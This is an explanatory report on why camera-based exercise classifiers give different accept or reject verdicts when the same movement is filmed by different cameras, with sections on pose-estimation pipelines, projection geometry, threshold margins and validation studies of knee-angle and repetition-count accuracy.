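# When the same vision classifier gives different verdicts on different cameras: viewpoint, lighting and hardware

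## How a camera-based system decides to accept or reject a movement

A camera-based movement classifier is a program that uses video to determine whether a person's movement or posture met some standard. Suppose a woman does one squat in front of two phones running the same app, which counts a squat only if the knee angle reaches 90 degrees or less. The phone on her left computes an angle of 88 degrees and counts the squat, while the phone on her right computes 93 degrees and doesn't. Both phones work properly, and the five-degree difference would hardly matter to a coach.

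In this report, a *performance* is one execution of a movement, such as this squat. The *verdict* is the system's final output on it: accept, reject or, in some designs, unable to judge. A *false acceptance* is accepting a performance that fell short of the standard, and a *false rejection* is rejecting one that met it. The woman either reached the required depth or didn't, so one of the two phones gave the wrong verdict, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

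Google's developer guide to pose classification lists fitness tracking among the most common uses of the technology, and there a verdict usually just adds one to a count. In other uses, the verdict has larger consequences. According to its App Store page, the iPhone app *PushUpLock* keeps chosen apps locked until the user has done the day's push-ups. As an alternative to the camera count, its maker offers a floor-detection method that it calls "more reliable". Republic Polytechnic's *Advancing fitness assessment through AI-powered calisthenics monitoring* (2026) reports that in Singapore a company has licensed a system that uses standard cameras to count push-ups and sit-ups for fitness assessment. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) adds competitive judging and physical therapy, where a program could correct a patient with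 no therapist present.

### From video to keypoints

Most of these systems work in stages, each passing a smaller set of numbers to the next. Google offers free components for building one in ML Kit, its toolkit for running machine learning on phones, and documents them in enough detail to trace how the system processes a squat at each stage.

The camera first delivers a series of still frames. Google's *Detect poses with ML Kit on Android* calls for images of at least 480 by 360 pixels, with the person filling at least 256 by 256 of them, and says that poor focus can reduce accuracy. Google's *Pose Landmarker*, a related tool, processes every frame of a recorded video in order, but in live mode it drops frames when the software is busy. A slow phone in live mode may therefore skip the frame that shows the lowest point of a squat.

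The next step is pose estimation, in which a neural network locates the body's joints in each frame. ML Kit returns 33 estimated points, called *keypoints*, from the nose to the toes. To save time on video, the software finds the most prominent person once and then tracks that person from frame to frame, searching again only when it loses them. If the feet are out of the picture, the model still returns coordinates for them, beyond the edge of the frame, with a low confidence score. A developer can have the app return "unable to judge" when the score is low. Otherwise, the app will compute a knee angle from an ankle that was outside the picture.

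At this stage, Pose Landmarker already discards any detection whose confidence is below 0.5, unless the developer changes the setting. It has similar cut-offs for whether a pose is present and whether tracking has succeeded. Two recordings of the same squat can therefore get different results if only one passes these cut-offs, even before the system measures the knee.

### From keypoints to a count

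The keypoints then have to become *features*, numbers that describe the posture. Joint angles are the obvious choice. Google's sample code takes three keypoints, with the joint of interest in the middle, and compares the directions of the two lines that meet there:

angle = | atan2(y₃ − y₂, x₃ − x₂) − atan2(y₁ − y₂, x₁ − x₂) |

For a squat, point 1 would be the hip, point 2 the knee and point 3 the ankle. The code uses the function atan2 to find the directions of the lines from knee to hip and from knee to ankle in the picture, then converts the difference between them to degrees. If the result exceeds 180, the code subtracts it from 360. A straight leg gives an angle near 180 degrees, and a deep squat gives one well below 90.

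The same guide warns that the angle this formula computes varies with the angle between the person and the camera, because the formula uses only x and y, the horizontal and vertical positions in the picture. Google advises using a level, head-on image and suggests that developers try adding z, the estimated depth. A head-on view suits the guide's example, the yoga pose Warrior II, because the arms and legs spread out across the picture. It suits a squat much less well, because the knees of someone facing the camera bend towards the lens.

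Google counts repetitions using distances between joints (wrist to shoulder, ankle to hip, one wrist to the other). The developer collects a few hundred images of each exercise, sorted into "up" and "down" positions, runs pose estimation on them and stores the distances. Before measuring, the program rescales every body to the same torso size and turns the torso upright. Someone who stands twice as far away appears half as tall but gets roughly the same measurements, and tilting the phone slightly has little effect. Neither correction compensates for moving the camera round to the person's side.

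These numbers go to a simple classifier, a k-nearest-neighbours algorithm (k-NN), which keeps all the samples and labels a new pose according to the few closest to it. MediaPipe's *Pose Classification*, a fuller account of the same design, describes two searches. The first removes samples that match the new pose in most distances but differ in a few, since one differently bent joint can mean a different pose. The second ranks the remaining samples by their average difference from the new pose. The output is a probability for each pose, such as 0.8 for "down".

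A k-NN classifier labels a pose by its nearest neighbours among the samples, even when none of them is close. If all the "down" samples show squats from the side, a squat seen from the front still gets the label of the samples most like it. Both guides therefore recommend covering different camera angles, surroundings and body shapes. MediaPipe's developers hope that better depth estimates will eventually let them rotate every pose to a common orientation and need samples from fewer camera angles.

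Single frames are noisy, so the program smooths the probabilities over time with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new value with the running result:

smoothed value now = α × new value + (1 − α) × previous smoothed value

A small α suppresses one-frame glitches but slows the response. With α at 0.2, for example, if the classifier's probability for "down" jumps from 0 to 1, the smoothed probability takes five frames to rise above 0.6. Five frames last a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second and a third of a second at 15. If someone squats quickly and barely pauses at the bottom, a phone running at 30 frames per second might count the squat while one running at 15 might miss it, although both run identical code.

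In the last step, the program compares the score or joint angle with a *threshold*, the value at which the verdict changes, and uses the result to count repetitions. It marks the pose as entered when the probability of "down" rises above the threshold, then marks it as exited and adds one to the count when the probability falls back below. MediaPipe sets the exit threshold slightly lower than the entry threshold so that the program doesn't count extra repetitions when a user pauses halfway and the probability fluctuates around a single value.

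That gap prevents double counting, but it doesn't help with a squat that only just reaches the entry threshold. If entry is at 0.60 and the probability peaks at 0.61 on one phone and 0.59 on the other, the first phone counts a squat and the second records no event. The second phone's user sees that the count didn't go up, but not how close the probability came to the threshold.

Other developers use different components. In a University of Bologna thesis from the academic year 2025–26, Cridlig also starts from MediaPipe's keypoints, but passes the sequence of joint angles to a neural network that recognises 16 categories of exercise. A separate model, RepNet, counts the repetitions and works on any kind of movement. A counter of this sort can get the number of squats right without assessing whether they were deep enough.

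### Classifiers that judge the video directly

All of this depends on the keypoints, so a badly placed knee affects every later step. *Markerless Pose Estimation for Resistance Training Technique Assessment* (2026) reports that the accuracy of such methods remains sensitive to camera viewpoint, occlusion (something blocking the view) and image quality. Parmar, Gharat and Rhodin (2022), in *Domain Knowledge-Informed Self-Supervised Representations for Workout Form Assessment*, found the problem severe in real gyms, where people prop a phone wherever there is room and racks and barbells hide parts of the body. Errors in the estimated pose could obscure the subtle faults they wanted to detect.

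One system skips the skeleton and learns directly from the images. Lifters doing the same exercise are in about the same pose whenever the barbell is at the same relative height, regardless of the lifter or the camera position. The network was therefore trained to produce similar internal descriptions for frames with matching bar heights and different descriptions for frames without, which pushed those descriptions to depend on posture rather than camera angle. It was then trained to recognise faulty postures using a smaller set of videos labelled by trainers. The learned features detected errors better than off-the-shelf pose estimators did.

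Researchers have since tried general-purpose models that take video and answer questions about it in words. These models need no keypoints and no training on the exercise, but so far they have judged form poorly. Monte e Freitas and colleagues tested whether such models could tell if people in frontal videos had followed guidelines such as keeping the back straight. The models' balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on correct and faulty performances) was between 52% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing, and they tended to answer "correct" whatever the video showed.

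Newer models do better, though not by much. In *X-AQA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge exercise correctness on a dataset kept out of their own model's training. They used macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each of the two possible answers, then averages the two scores. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 57, against 48 for random answers, with an uncertainty of about five points on each figure. Specialist models generally did better on the datasets they had trained on, but their results still depended heavily on the fault. On back squats, the motion-based model of Parmar and colleagues has an F1 of 0.83 for knees that travel too far forward and only 0.42 for knees that cave inward.

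*FitAQA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested perception and judgement separately across 30 bodyweight exercises. Models were asked first which of several neutral descriptions fitted the body's position, and then whether the execution was correct. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 57.8% at spotting errors from the video alone, barely above the 54.1% of random guessing. Its score rose to 94.4% when it was also given the correct description of the posture, and to 95.8% when it was given the description without the video. The model could judge a posture described in words but could not reliably recognise it in the video. A system that skips the skeleton therefore still depends on the picture, but any misreading happens inside the model, where a developer can no longer print out the knee angle and check it.

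Some systems combine the appearance of the video with the movement of a three-dimensional skeleton. *From 3D Pose to Prose* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BioCoach, a live fitness coaching system that feeds both to a language model so that its advice can refer to a specific joint and a specific range of degrees.

### Why a small change can reverse the verdict

Whatever its design, the system eventually converts a continuous quantity, such as a knee angle, into a verdict of accept or reject. An error of half a degree can change the verdict when the angle is close to the threshold, while an error of five degrees has no effect when the angle is far from it.

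What matters, then, is the *margin*, the distance between a performance's score and the threshold, compared with how much the readings scatter. A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose that camera readings of one performance vary around a score s in the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ, and that the system accepts any reading above a threshold T. Each camera then accepts with probability

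p = Φ((s − T)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. (For a knee angle, where lower is better, the margin is T − s.) Two cameras disagree if the first accepts and the second rejects, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. If their errors are independent, the chance of a split verdict is therefore 2p(1 − p).

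| Margin on the passing side | Chance that one camera accepts | Chance that two cameras disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (at the threshold) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 69% | 43% |
| 1σ | 84% | 27% |
| 2σ | 98% | 4% |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Suppose σ is 4 degrees for the woman's knee. If her squat averages 88 degrees across many cameras, her margin is 2 degrees, or half of σ, and two phones will disagree about the squat 43% of the time. If she lowers her average to 82 degrees, the same phones running the same software will disagree 4% of the time. She would still notice over a whole workout, because if all the errors are independent, more than a third of her ten-squat sets will include at least one disagreement.

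A system's rate of disagreement depends on how many performances fall near the threshold, so no single rate holds for all users. When scores spread evenly over a range much wider than σ, the expected number of split verdicts equals the number of performances in a band about 1.13σ wide. If knee angles spread evenly from 70 to 110 degrees and σ is 4 degrees, about 11% of squats get split verdicts. A class of beginners who all stop close to 90 degrees would produce far more. A test on people who either squat deep or barely bend their knees would produce almost none, which would make the system look excellent.

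The model's weakest assumption is that the phones' errors are independent. Two phones with the same pose estimator may misplace the same knee under the same baggy trousers. Their errors are then correlated, so the phones disagree less often than the formula predicts, even though both may be wrong. Some of the variation in verdicts may also be unrelated to the cameras. Monte e Freitas and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at a setting that leaves some randomness in how it words its answer, so the same video file, submitted twice, could get two different verdicts.

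The model also gives both cameras the same average reading, but a difference in position can make their averages differ. If one phone's readings average 86 degrees and the other's 94, again with σ at 4, the first accepts 84% of the time and the second 16%, and they disagree on 73% of attempts at the same squat. With a shared average and only random scatter, independent cameras disagree at most 50% of the time. A higher rate on a repeated movement points to a systematic difference between the cameras, and their positions are the most likely cause to check first.

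## How camera position changes the measured posture

A camera flattens a three-dimensional body into a two-dimensional picture, so its position determines which parts of a posture are visible and in what proportions. Two phones filming the same squat from different positions can therefore measure different knee angles, even if both place every keypoint perfectly.

### Turning the camera

The knee angle that Google's sample code calculates from the picture positions of the hip (A), knee (B) and ankle (C) can also be written as

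θ = arccos( (A − B)·(C − B) / (|A − B| × |C − B|) )

The dot means multiplying the horizontal parts of the two lines, multiplying their vertical parts and adding the results. The bars mean length.

Suppose the camera is level and far away. Let x be a point's front-to-back position relative to the person, y its height and z its left-to-right position. A *side-on view*, with the camera at right angles to the direction the person faces, shows x and y. If someone then moves the camera round the person by an angle φ, the point's height in the picture stays the same, but its horizontal position becomes

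x cos φ + z sin φ

In a squat where the knee bends straight forward, the hip, knee and ankle have the same z, so only the first term affects the distances between them. Front-to-back distances are multiplied by cos φ, which reduces them to 87% of their true size at 30 degrees and 71% at 45 degrees, while vertical distances don't change.

Take a knee bent to exactly 90 degrees, with the thigh and shank (the lower leg) sloping equally. From the knee, the hip is one unit back and one unit up, and the ankle is one unit back and one unit down. Side-on, the formula gives arccos(0), or 90 degrees. With the camera turned by 45 degrees, both points appear only 0.71 units back, and the formula gives arccos(−1/3), or about 109 degrees. For any true angle θ with equal slopes, the apparent angle is

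2 × arctan( tan(θ/2) / cos φ )

| Camera turned from side-on | True angle 60° | True angle 90° | True angle 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 60° | 90° | 120° |
| 15° | 62° | 92° | 122° |
| 30° | 67° | 98° | 127° |
| 45° | 78° | 109° | 136° |
| 60° | 98° | 127° | 148° |

If an app accepts any knee angle of 100 degrees or less, it accepts the 90-degree squat filmed from 30 degrees off side-on but rejects it from 45. Turning the camera by about 24 degrees is enough to produce the difference between the two phones in the opening example, because a squat that measures 88 degrees from the side then measures 93.

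For small turns, the error grows roughly with the square of φ. Turning the camera by 10 degrees adds less than 1 degree to a 90-degree knee, and turning it by 20 degrees adds about 3.6 degrees. Small mistakes in camera placement therefore matter little for this angle, but the error rises quickly with larger turns.

The measured knee angle depends on the slopes of the thigh and shank as well as the true angle between them. If the thigh is horizontal and the shank vertical, turning the camera shortens the thigh in the picture without tilting it, so the knee still measures 90 degrees until the view is fully frontal. At that point the thigh shrinks to a point and the angle is undefined. In most squats, the thigh and shank are not exactly horizontal and vertical. With the thigh 20 degrees above horizontal and the shank leaning 20 degrees forward, a true 90-degree angle measures 103 degrees from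 a camera turned 45 degrees from the side view.

Two people with the same knee angle can get different readings from the same camera because one person's shins lean further forward, so a developer can't correct the reading by subtracting a fixed number of degrees for each camera position.

### Distance and height

Cameras are rarely far enough away for this geometry to hold exactly. An object's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so nearer body parts look larger. When the torso is 0.9 metres from the camera, a limb 0.3 metres closer is magnified 1.5 times as much as the torso (0.9/0.6). When the torso is 3.6 metres away, the limb is magnified only 1.09 times as much (3.6/3.3). *Evaluation of Smartphone Camera Positioning on Artificial Intelligence Pose Estimation Accuracy* used these as its nearest and farthest distances and found that squat counts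 varied with distance.

Rescaling every body to the same torso size, as Google's repetition counter does, doesn't correct for perspective, because it scales the whole skeleton by one factor while perspective enlarges each part by a different one. Joint angles also change when the hip, knee and ankle are at different distances from the camera, though usually less than lengths do.

Even a small turn of the camera can distort measured distances. *Phase Segmentation and Phase-Specific Kinematic Feature Extraction of Hurdle Clearance* estimates geometrically that a side-view camera would misjudge where a hurdler lands by about 5 centimetres when the camera is 5 degrees off and 21 centimetres when it is 20 degrees off. Shrinkage by cos 5° would account for only 4 millimetres per metre, so most of the error at small angles presumably comes from perspective.

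Camera height changes the reading in the opposite direction. If a distant side-on camera moves up and tilts down by an angle ε, vertical distances in the image shrink by cos ε but front-to-back distances don't, so the knee looks more bent than it is. For example, if the thigh and shin slope equally, a squat that stops at 95 degrees measures 87 degrees from a camera tilted down by 30 degrees. An app with a 90-degree threshold would wrongly accept it. A phone on the floor, tilted up, has the same effect.

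Unusual camera heights also make the keypoints less reliable. *Unconstrained Multi-view Human Pose Estimation with Algebraic Priors* (2026) shows examples from steep overhead cameras in which existing methods place the arms at the same depth as the torso. Low cameras are a problem for a different reason: few training pictures are taken from them. In *Comparison of marker-less 2D image-based methods for infant pose estimation*, every method, including human labelling, was less accurate from a diagonal camera than from directly above. In an everyday picture of an adult, the equivalent of that diagonal camera would be very close to the floor. MediaPipe performed worst, although the researchers had hoped it would do better because its training data included 25,000 frames of fitness exercises.

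### Hidden joints and swapped sides

A pose estimator has to infer the position of any joint hidden from the camera. From the side, the near leg hides much of the far one, and from the front, a raised thigh can point straight at the lens and cover the hip behind it. Equipment also hides joints, particularly in gyms.

The bench press is a good example, because the lifter lies down and the barbell crosses the arms. *Markerless Pose Estimation for Resistance Training Technique Assessment* reports that only 73.6% of bench-press frames were usable, compared with 99.7% for squats. A frame counted as usable if the software returned valid coordinates for all the joints it needed, even if it put those joints in the wrong place. The researchers had already removed videos with severe occlusion or extreme viewpoints, so the figures are likely to be lower for an app that analyzes whatever its users film.

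Software can also confuse left and right, since a person's outline looks similar from the front and from the back. The model in *Unsupervised Monocular 3D Keypoint Discovery from Multi-View Diffusion Priors* (2025) sometimes mixes up a person's hands when they face the other way. It learns keypoints without labels, so it has no built-in way to tell the two sides apart. Standard pose estimators learn from labelled joints and should make this mistake less often. A swap matters little in a symmetrical squat, but in a lunge it can assign the back knee's angle to the front knee.

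### Errors measured on real people

The simplest way to isolate the camera's effect is to keep the body still. In *Markerless Pose Estimation for Resistance Training Technique Assessment*, a lifter held a squat inside a power rack while the camera moved about 270 degrees around the lifter. The estimated knee angle changed substantially, with the largest deviations where the rack partly hid the legs. The paper plots these changes without summarising them in degrees. It also uses the side-on estimate as its reference, so the experiment shows how much the estimates differed between views but not how far each was from the true angle.

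Baldinger, Reimer and Senner (2025), in *Influence of the Camera Viewing Angle on OpenPose Validity in Motion Analysis*, tested OpenPose, a widely used pose estimator, against an independent reference. They recruited 20 healthy adults to do six lunges each, and analysed the 16 with complete data. Four iPads filmed simultaneously and diagonally from the front left, front right, back left and back right, and OpenPose located the joints in each video. For the reference, twelve laboratory cameras tracked reflective markers on the body, the standard method for measuring movement accurately.

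| Camera | Root mean square error, knee, whole movement | Mean absolute error, right knee, deepest point | Mean absolute error, left knee, deepest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front left | 29.4° | 30.2° | 33.3° |
| Front right | 18.2° | 22.7° | 23.1° |
| Back left | 16.7° | 9.4° | 9.7° |
| Back right | 15.5° | 8.9° | 14.3° |

Root mean square error is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. The errors were greatest around the deepest point, where an exercise app usually applies its threshold. They were smaller there for the cameras behind the person, probably because the limbs hid less of the hips and shoulders.

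Averaging across people hides much of this. At the deepest point, the front-left camera gave a mean right-knee angle of 107 degrees, close to the marker system's 111, even though its readings were off by 30 degrees on average. Some were far too high and others far too low, so adding 4 degrees to every reading would barely help. Correlations can also be high despite such errors. That camera's knee angles had a correlation of 0.76 with the marker system's, large by the paper's standard, because they rose and fell at about the right times.

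At one moment in one person's lunge, the measured knee angle was 51.5 degrees from the front left, 56.9 from the front right, 68.2 from the back right and 99.3 from the back left. Baldinger and colleagues saw no obvious keypoint errors in the individual pictures and pointed to perspective as the cause, although they also suggested that OpenPose may place the hip differently from view to view.

The projection geometry suggests that foreshortening can't be the main cause of the disagreement. The front-right and back-left cameras stood roughly opposite each other. From far away and at the same level, opposite cameras record mirror images of a body, which have the same angles. Yet these two cameras' measurements differed by 42 degrees. Close-range perspective may account for part of the gap, but keypoint placement and hidden joints probably matter a great deal, so even a perfect correction for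 camera direction would leave some disagreement.

The study tested only one exercise and one pose estimator. It had no purely frontal or side-on camera, so it can't show how much accuracy a user loses by moving away from those standard views.

*Comparative Analysis of Markerless Motion-Capture Models for Assessing Football Kinematics* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a faster movement, the long pass. The researchers filmed 12 elite players making 15 passes each, using two phones placed 3 metres away at 15 and 35 degrees to the player's front right. The players also wore Xsens suits, which measure movement with 17 sensors. The researchers tested three pose estimators, MediaPipe Pose, DWPose and YOLO-Pose.

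With the camera at 15 degrees, MediaPipe's root mean square error was 21.5 degrees for the kicking knee and 11.6 for the supporting knee. DWPose had similar errors. Both models were generally more accurate at 15 degrees than at 35, especially on the knees, but MediaPipe followed the movement of the left shoulder better at 35. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models measure a joint most accurately when it bends in a plane facing the camera. If so, no single camera position suits every joint, and the best position for one joint can change during the kick.

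MediaPipe's average differences from the suit at key moments show how unevenly a change of viewpoint affects the body:

| Joint and phase of the kick | Phone at 15° | Phone at 35° |
|---|---|---|
| Left knee, backswing | −1.4° | −0.9° |
| Left hip, backswing | 1.7° | 12.0° |
| Right hip, follow-through | 4.3° | 19.3° |
| Left elbow, follow-through | −2.1° | 20.4° |

The two phones were different iPhone models, so the comparison doesn't fully separate viewpoint from hardware. The suit's measurements also contain errors, and the researchers matched its recordings to the videos by events in the movement instead of a shared clock. In a fast kick, a small timing error can look like a large angle error. But these problems don't readily explain why the average difference hardly changed for the left knee but changed by 22 degrees for the left elbow.

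### Estimating the missing depth

Calculating the angle in three dimensions would remove the effect of the camera's direction, but it requires accurate depth. Software can't estimate depth reliably from a single picture because the picture doesn't contain enough information.

Suppose the software knows that a thigh is L centimetres long and sees it from far away as l centimetres long. The difference in depth between the hip and the knee must then be

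± √(L² − l²)

The plus-or-minus sign means that the knee could be nearer to the camera than the hip or farther away, and both postures would produce the same picture. *Flexible Geometric Guidance for Probabilistic Human Pose Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) shows this kind of failure for people bending towards or away from the camera. Some of its estimated bodies had joints that matched the picture, but the torso was rotated backwards at the hips instead of forwards.

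The formula also magnifies small errors when a limb is almost parallel to the picture. If a 40-centimetre thigh seen exactly side-on appears 39 centimetres long because the hip keypoint is slightly off, the formula gives a depth difference of 9 centimetres instead of zero. At 45 degrees to the picture, the same 1-centimetre error changes the depth by only about 1 centimetre. Estimated depth is therefore least reliable in the side-on view, which is also the view where a two-dimensional knee angle requires the smallest correction for depth.

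Neural networks learn from examples which bodies and postures are likely, rather than applying this formula directly. *MetricPose* (2026) notes that the reliability of this knowledge depends on the training data. The body's size and distance are also hard to separate, because a small person nearby can look the same as a large person farther away.

Koleini, Helmy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Ray, Not the Depth*, measured how large the resulting error can be. They ran SAM 3D Body, a network that reconstructs a whole body from one image, on video from 31 cameras. The joints it predicted were typically within 8 pixels of the right place in the picture, or 0.9% of the diagonal of the box around the person. In space, however, the median position error was 1.5 metres, almost all of it towards or away from the camera. A close match to the picture is therefore no evidence of correct depth.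 The network had assumed a focal length (which determines how strongly a lens magnifies) 1.18 to 1.58 times the true one, and using the true focal lengths reduced the error to 59 millimetres. Moving an entire body nearer or farther doesn't change its knee angle, so the 1.5-metre error is a poor guide to errors in joint angles.

The best broad comparison of joint angles comes from Rode, Dunkel and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of monocular human pose estimation models for clinical movement analysis*. They tested 11 single-camera pose estimators on 2.2 million frames of 25 people exercising, with marker-based motion capture as the reference. Mean knee errors were larger in three dimensions (14.1 to 25.8 degrees) than in two (9.3 to 21.9 degrees). Elbow errors were smaller in three dimensions (16.3 to 26.0 degrees) than in two (21.5 to 28.9 degrees), perhaps because arms more often move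 out of the picture plane. In *Impact of Patient Orientation in Single- and Multi-View Camera Environments*, Jánošová, Lang and colleagues (2026) found that MediaPipe's three-dimensional output separated correct from faulty squats less well than its two-dimensional output, and they suspect poor depth estimates.

Rotating the estimated skeleton to a standard orientation, as MediaPipe's developers hope to do, can't remove errors already in the depth estimates. The system in *Concurrent Validity and Agreement of Viewpoint-Dependent Markerless Motion Tracking in Upper-Limb Assessment* turns every pose to face forward before measuring it, yet its accuracy still depended on the camera's position. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with motion capture, measurements of raising the arm sideways scored 0.82 from the front and 0.63 and 0.77 from two other positions. Measurements of shoulder rotation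 scored 0.47 from the front and 0.68 and 0.60 from oblique views. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the ranking of the camera positions could change with more participants.

*From RGB-D to RGB-Only* assessed the posture of people with Parkinson's disease and found that MediaPipe's head angles were much too high when the camera faced the person. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of judging depth from the front. Measurements from the side agreed better with their depth-based reference.

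More recent systems fit a model of the whole body, with connected segments and plausible joint movements, instead of estimating each joint separately. These constraints help only if they suit the task. *Validation of markerless human pose estimation methods for clinical assessment* found that one body-model method matched or beat experts' visual estimates of how far patients could bend an elbow, but was less accurate than the experts at estimating how far patients could straighten it.

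Testing a model on its own training data can also make such results look more general than they are. Mercadal-Baudart, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exercise quantification from single camera view markerless 3D pose estimation*, reported errors within 10 degrees for most of their measures. They had trained the three-dimensional model on all their motion-capture data, including the test sessions, so the figures don't show how it would perform on a new person.

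Kardolus, Hendriks and Jansen (2026), in *Direct Clinical Joint Angle Extraction from Parametric Body Model Rotation Matrices*, ran a stricter test in which the calibration (the fitting of model output to clinical angles) used to score each person excluded that person's data. With one phone at 45 degrees, the body models GEM-X and SAM 3D Body had mean knee errors of 4.3 to 5.3 degrees during walking, squatting and standing up from a chair. These errors are far smaller than those in Rode and colleagues' comparison, although the datasets differ. All nine participants were healthy young adults in a laboratory, and two of the three researchers work for a company that has filed a patent application on the method.

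The results were less consistent when the researchers combined squats from five camera positions, from frontal to 70 degrees on either side. GEM-X's mean knee error was 6.3 to 6.7 degrees, but its root mean square error was 10.7 to 11.5 degrees, which indicates that it was usually fairly close but occasionally far off. SAM 3D Body did better, with a mean error of 5.2 to 5.9 degrees and a root mean square error of 6.5 to 7.3 degrees. Both models still had difficulty following twisting movements, such as hip rotation, which Kardolus and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity of depth in a single view.

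## How camera position changes the verdict

The effect of an angle error depends on the margin, so researchers can't tell from angle errors alone how often camera position changes the verdict. They have to measure changes in the verdict directly.

### Counting squats and push-ups from 12 positions

In *Evaluation of Smartphone Camera Positioning on Artificial Intelligence Pose Estimation Accuracy*, Oliosi, Ferreira and colleagues tested an app's counting system on 44 healthy university students. Half did squats and half did push-ups, in sets of about five. The phones stood on the floor in 12 positions, which combined three angles (in front of the person, diagonally in front at 45 degrees, and directly to the side) with four distances (90, 180, 200 and 360 centimetres).

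The system uses MoveNet, a small pose estimator from Google, to find 17 keypoints in each frame. A neural network then labels the frame as "squat-down", "squat-up" or something else, and a counter adds a repetition when the labels go from up to down and back to up. An exercise physiologist and a physical therapist independently counted the valid repetitions in every video, and their counts always agreed. A video counted as a success only if the system's count matched theirs exactly.

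| Exercise and view | 90 cm | 180 cm | 200 cm | 360 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squat, side | 0% | 28.6% | 36.4% | 23.8% |
| Squat, diagonal | 45.5% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| Squat, front | 86.4% | 81.0% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Push-up, side | 68.4% | 77.3% | 66.7% | 73.7% |
| Push-up, diagonal | 85.7% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 55.0% |
| Push-up, front | 36.8% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

The paper calls these figures detection rates and defines them as the percentage of repetitions counted correctly. However, their standard deviations fit a yes-or-no score for each video, so 95.5% means 21 of 22 videos.

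Camera position made a large difference that the overall success rates for squats (61.5%) and push-ups (61.1%) don't show. With the phone 2 metres away on the diagonal, the system counted squats exactly for all but one person. When the phone was 90 centimetres to the side, it miscounted every set by exactly five repetitions. The sets were about five squats long, so it presumably counted none.

An exact-match score treats a count of four the same as a count of zero, but the average errors show that the system made both small and large mistakes. From the side, it was off by an average of 0.71 repetitions at 180 centimetres and 0.64 at 200 centimetres. Together with the success rates, these averages show that every wrong count in those positions was off by exactly one. From the side at 360 centimetres, the wrong counts were off by about four on average. Someone keeping a workout diary could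 accept an error of one repetition, but not an error of four.

Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. With the camera on the diagonal, the squat results at 180, 200 and 360 centimetres differ by a single participant, so they give no reason to prefer 200 centimetres to 360. Some figures also come from fewer than 22 people. The percentages and standard deviations for frontal push-ups at 180 and 200 centimetres imply only 15 participants.

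The researchers used three phone models (iPhone 11, iPhone 13 and Samsung Galaxy A52) but didn't analyse them separately. Their statistical models included the camera's angle and distance and the participant, but not the phone. The paper doesn't report which phone filmed from which position, so differences between phones could account for part of the differences between positions, although they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0% to 95.5%. It also doesn't report whether several phones recorded the same set at once, so the results give the accuracy at each position but not how often paired recordings disagreed.

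The students were all trying to do the exercise properly, so the study tested how well the system counts good repetitions. It provides little evidence about whether a badly placed camera would also make the system accept bad ones.

### How well faulty repetitions stand out

Jánošová and colleagues filmed five volunteers doing three exercises: raising the right arm sideways, moving it backwards behind the body, and squatting. The volunteers did each exercise facing 11 different directions, alternating five correct repetitions with five faulty ones, for a total of 1,650 repetitions. Each faulty repetition contained a deliberate error that the researchers had chosen with physiotherapists, such as stopping a squat too high, lifting the heels or letting the knees cave inward. Three identical iPhones filmed at the same time, so the hardware didn't vary, and together they covered 29 viewing angles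 from one full profile to the other.

The system in this study has no fixed threshold such as 90 degrees. It compares patients with their own correct repetitions. For each moment of the movement, it stores the average angle μ across the correct repetitions and a tolerance τ, which is larger when those repetitions vary more. It then gives an angle F, measured at the same moment of another repetition, an error score:

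e = 0 if |F − μ| ≤ τ, and otherwise the smaller of 1 and (|F − μ| − τ)/τ

If the average is 90 degrees and the tolerance is 6, for example, an angle of 95 scores 0, an angle of 99 scores 0.5, and anything from 102 upwards scores 1. The average of e over all frames is the repetition's error score, E. The researchers then define *separability* as

Ψ = E(faulty repetition) − average E(correct repetitions)

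Separability is 1 when the faulty repetition gets the worst possible score and the correct ones get a perfect score, and 0 when the faulty repetition scores no worse than the correct ones. A poor viewpoint can lower separability by making the error look smaller in the picture, or by making the keypoints so unsteady that the tolerance widens enough to include the error.

The best angles were 15, 20 and 30 degrees from the front, towards the person's right. The researchers chose them by combining the two-dimensional results of MediaPipe and a second pose estimator, YOLO26. These are MediaPipe's scores:

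| Exercise | Separability from the front | Best angle | Separability at that angle | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the arm sideways | 0.58 | 15° | 0.66 | 14% |
| Moving the arm backwards | 0.55 | 20° | 0.60 | 9% |
| Squat | 0.43 | 30° | 0.55 | 28% |

The paper reports the average of the three gains, 16.9%, as the benefit of a well-placed camera. This figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best angles and measured the gain on the same recordings. With only five people, the scores are also noisy. A squat is roughly symmetrical, so a camera 10 degrees to the right should do about as well as one 10 degrees to the left, but MediaPipe scored 0.51 from the right and 0.33 from the left. That difference is larger than the gain from moving the camera from the front to 30 degrees.

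Separability measures how well errors stand out, but it can't be converted into a rate of wrong verdicts. Suppose correct repetitions average 0.10 and faulty ones 0.65, which gives a separability of 0.55. If all the scores lie close to those averages, a threshold of 0.4 separates the two groups perfectly. If the scores are widely scattered around the same averages, that threshold produces both false acceptances and false rejections.

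The method also overstates how well the correct repetitions fit, because it scores them against a model built from those same repetitions. A correct repetition on another day would probably fit the model less well, which would lower the separability. However, averaging over all frames makes brief errors look minor. Failing to raise the arm far enough scored low from every angle because the error appears only near the top of the movement. Knees that travel past the toes, by contrast, stay there for much of the squat. An app that checks only the highest or lowest point of a movement could detect the brief error more easily.

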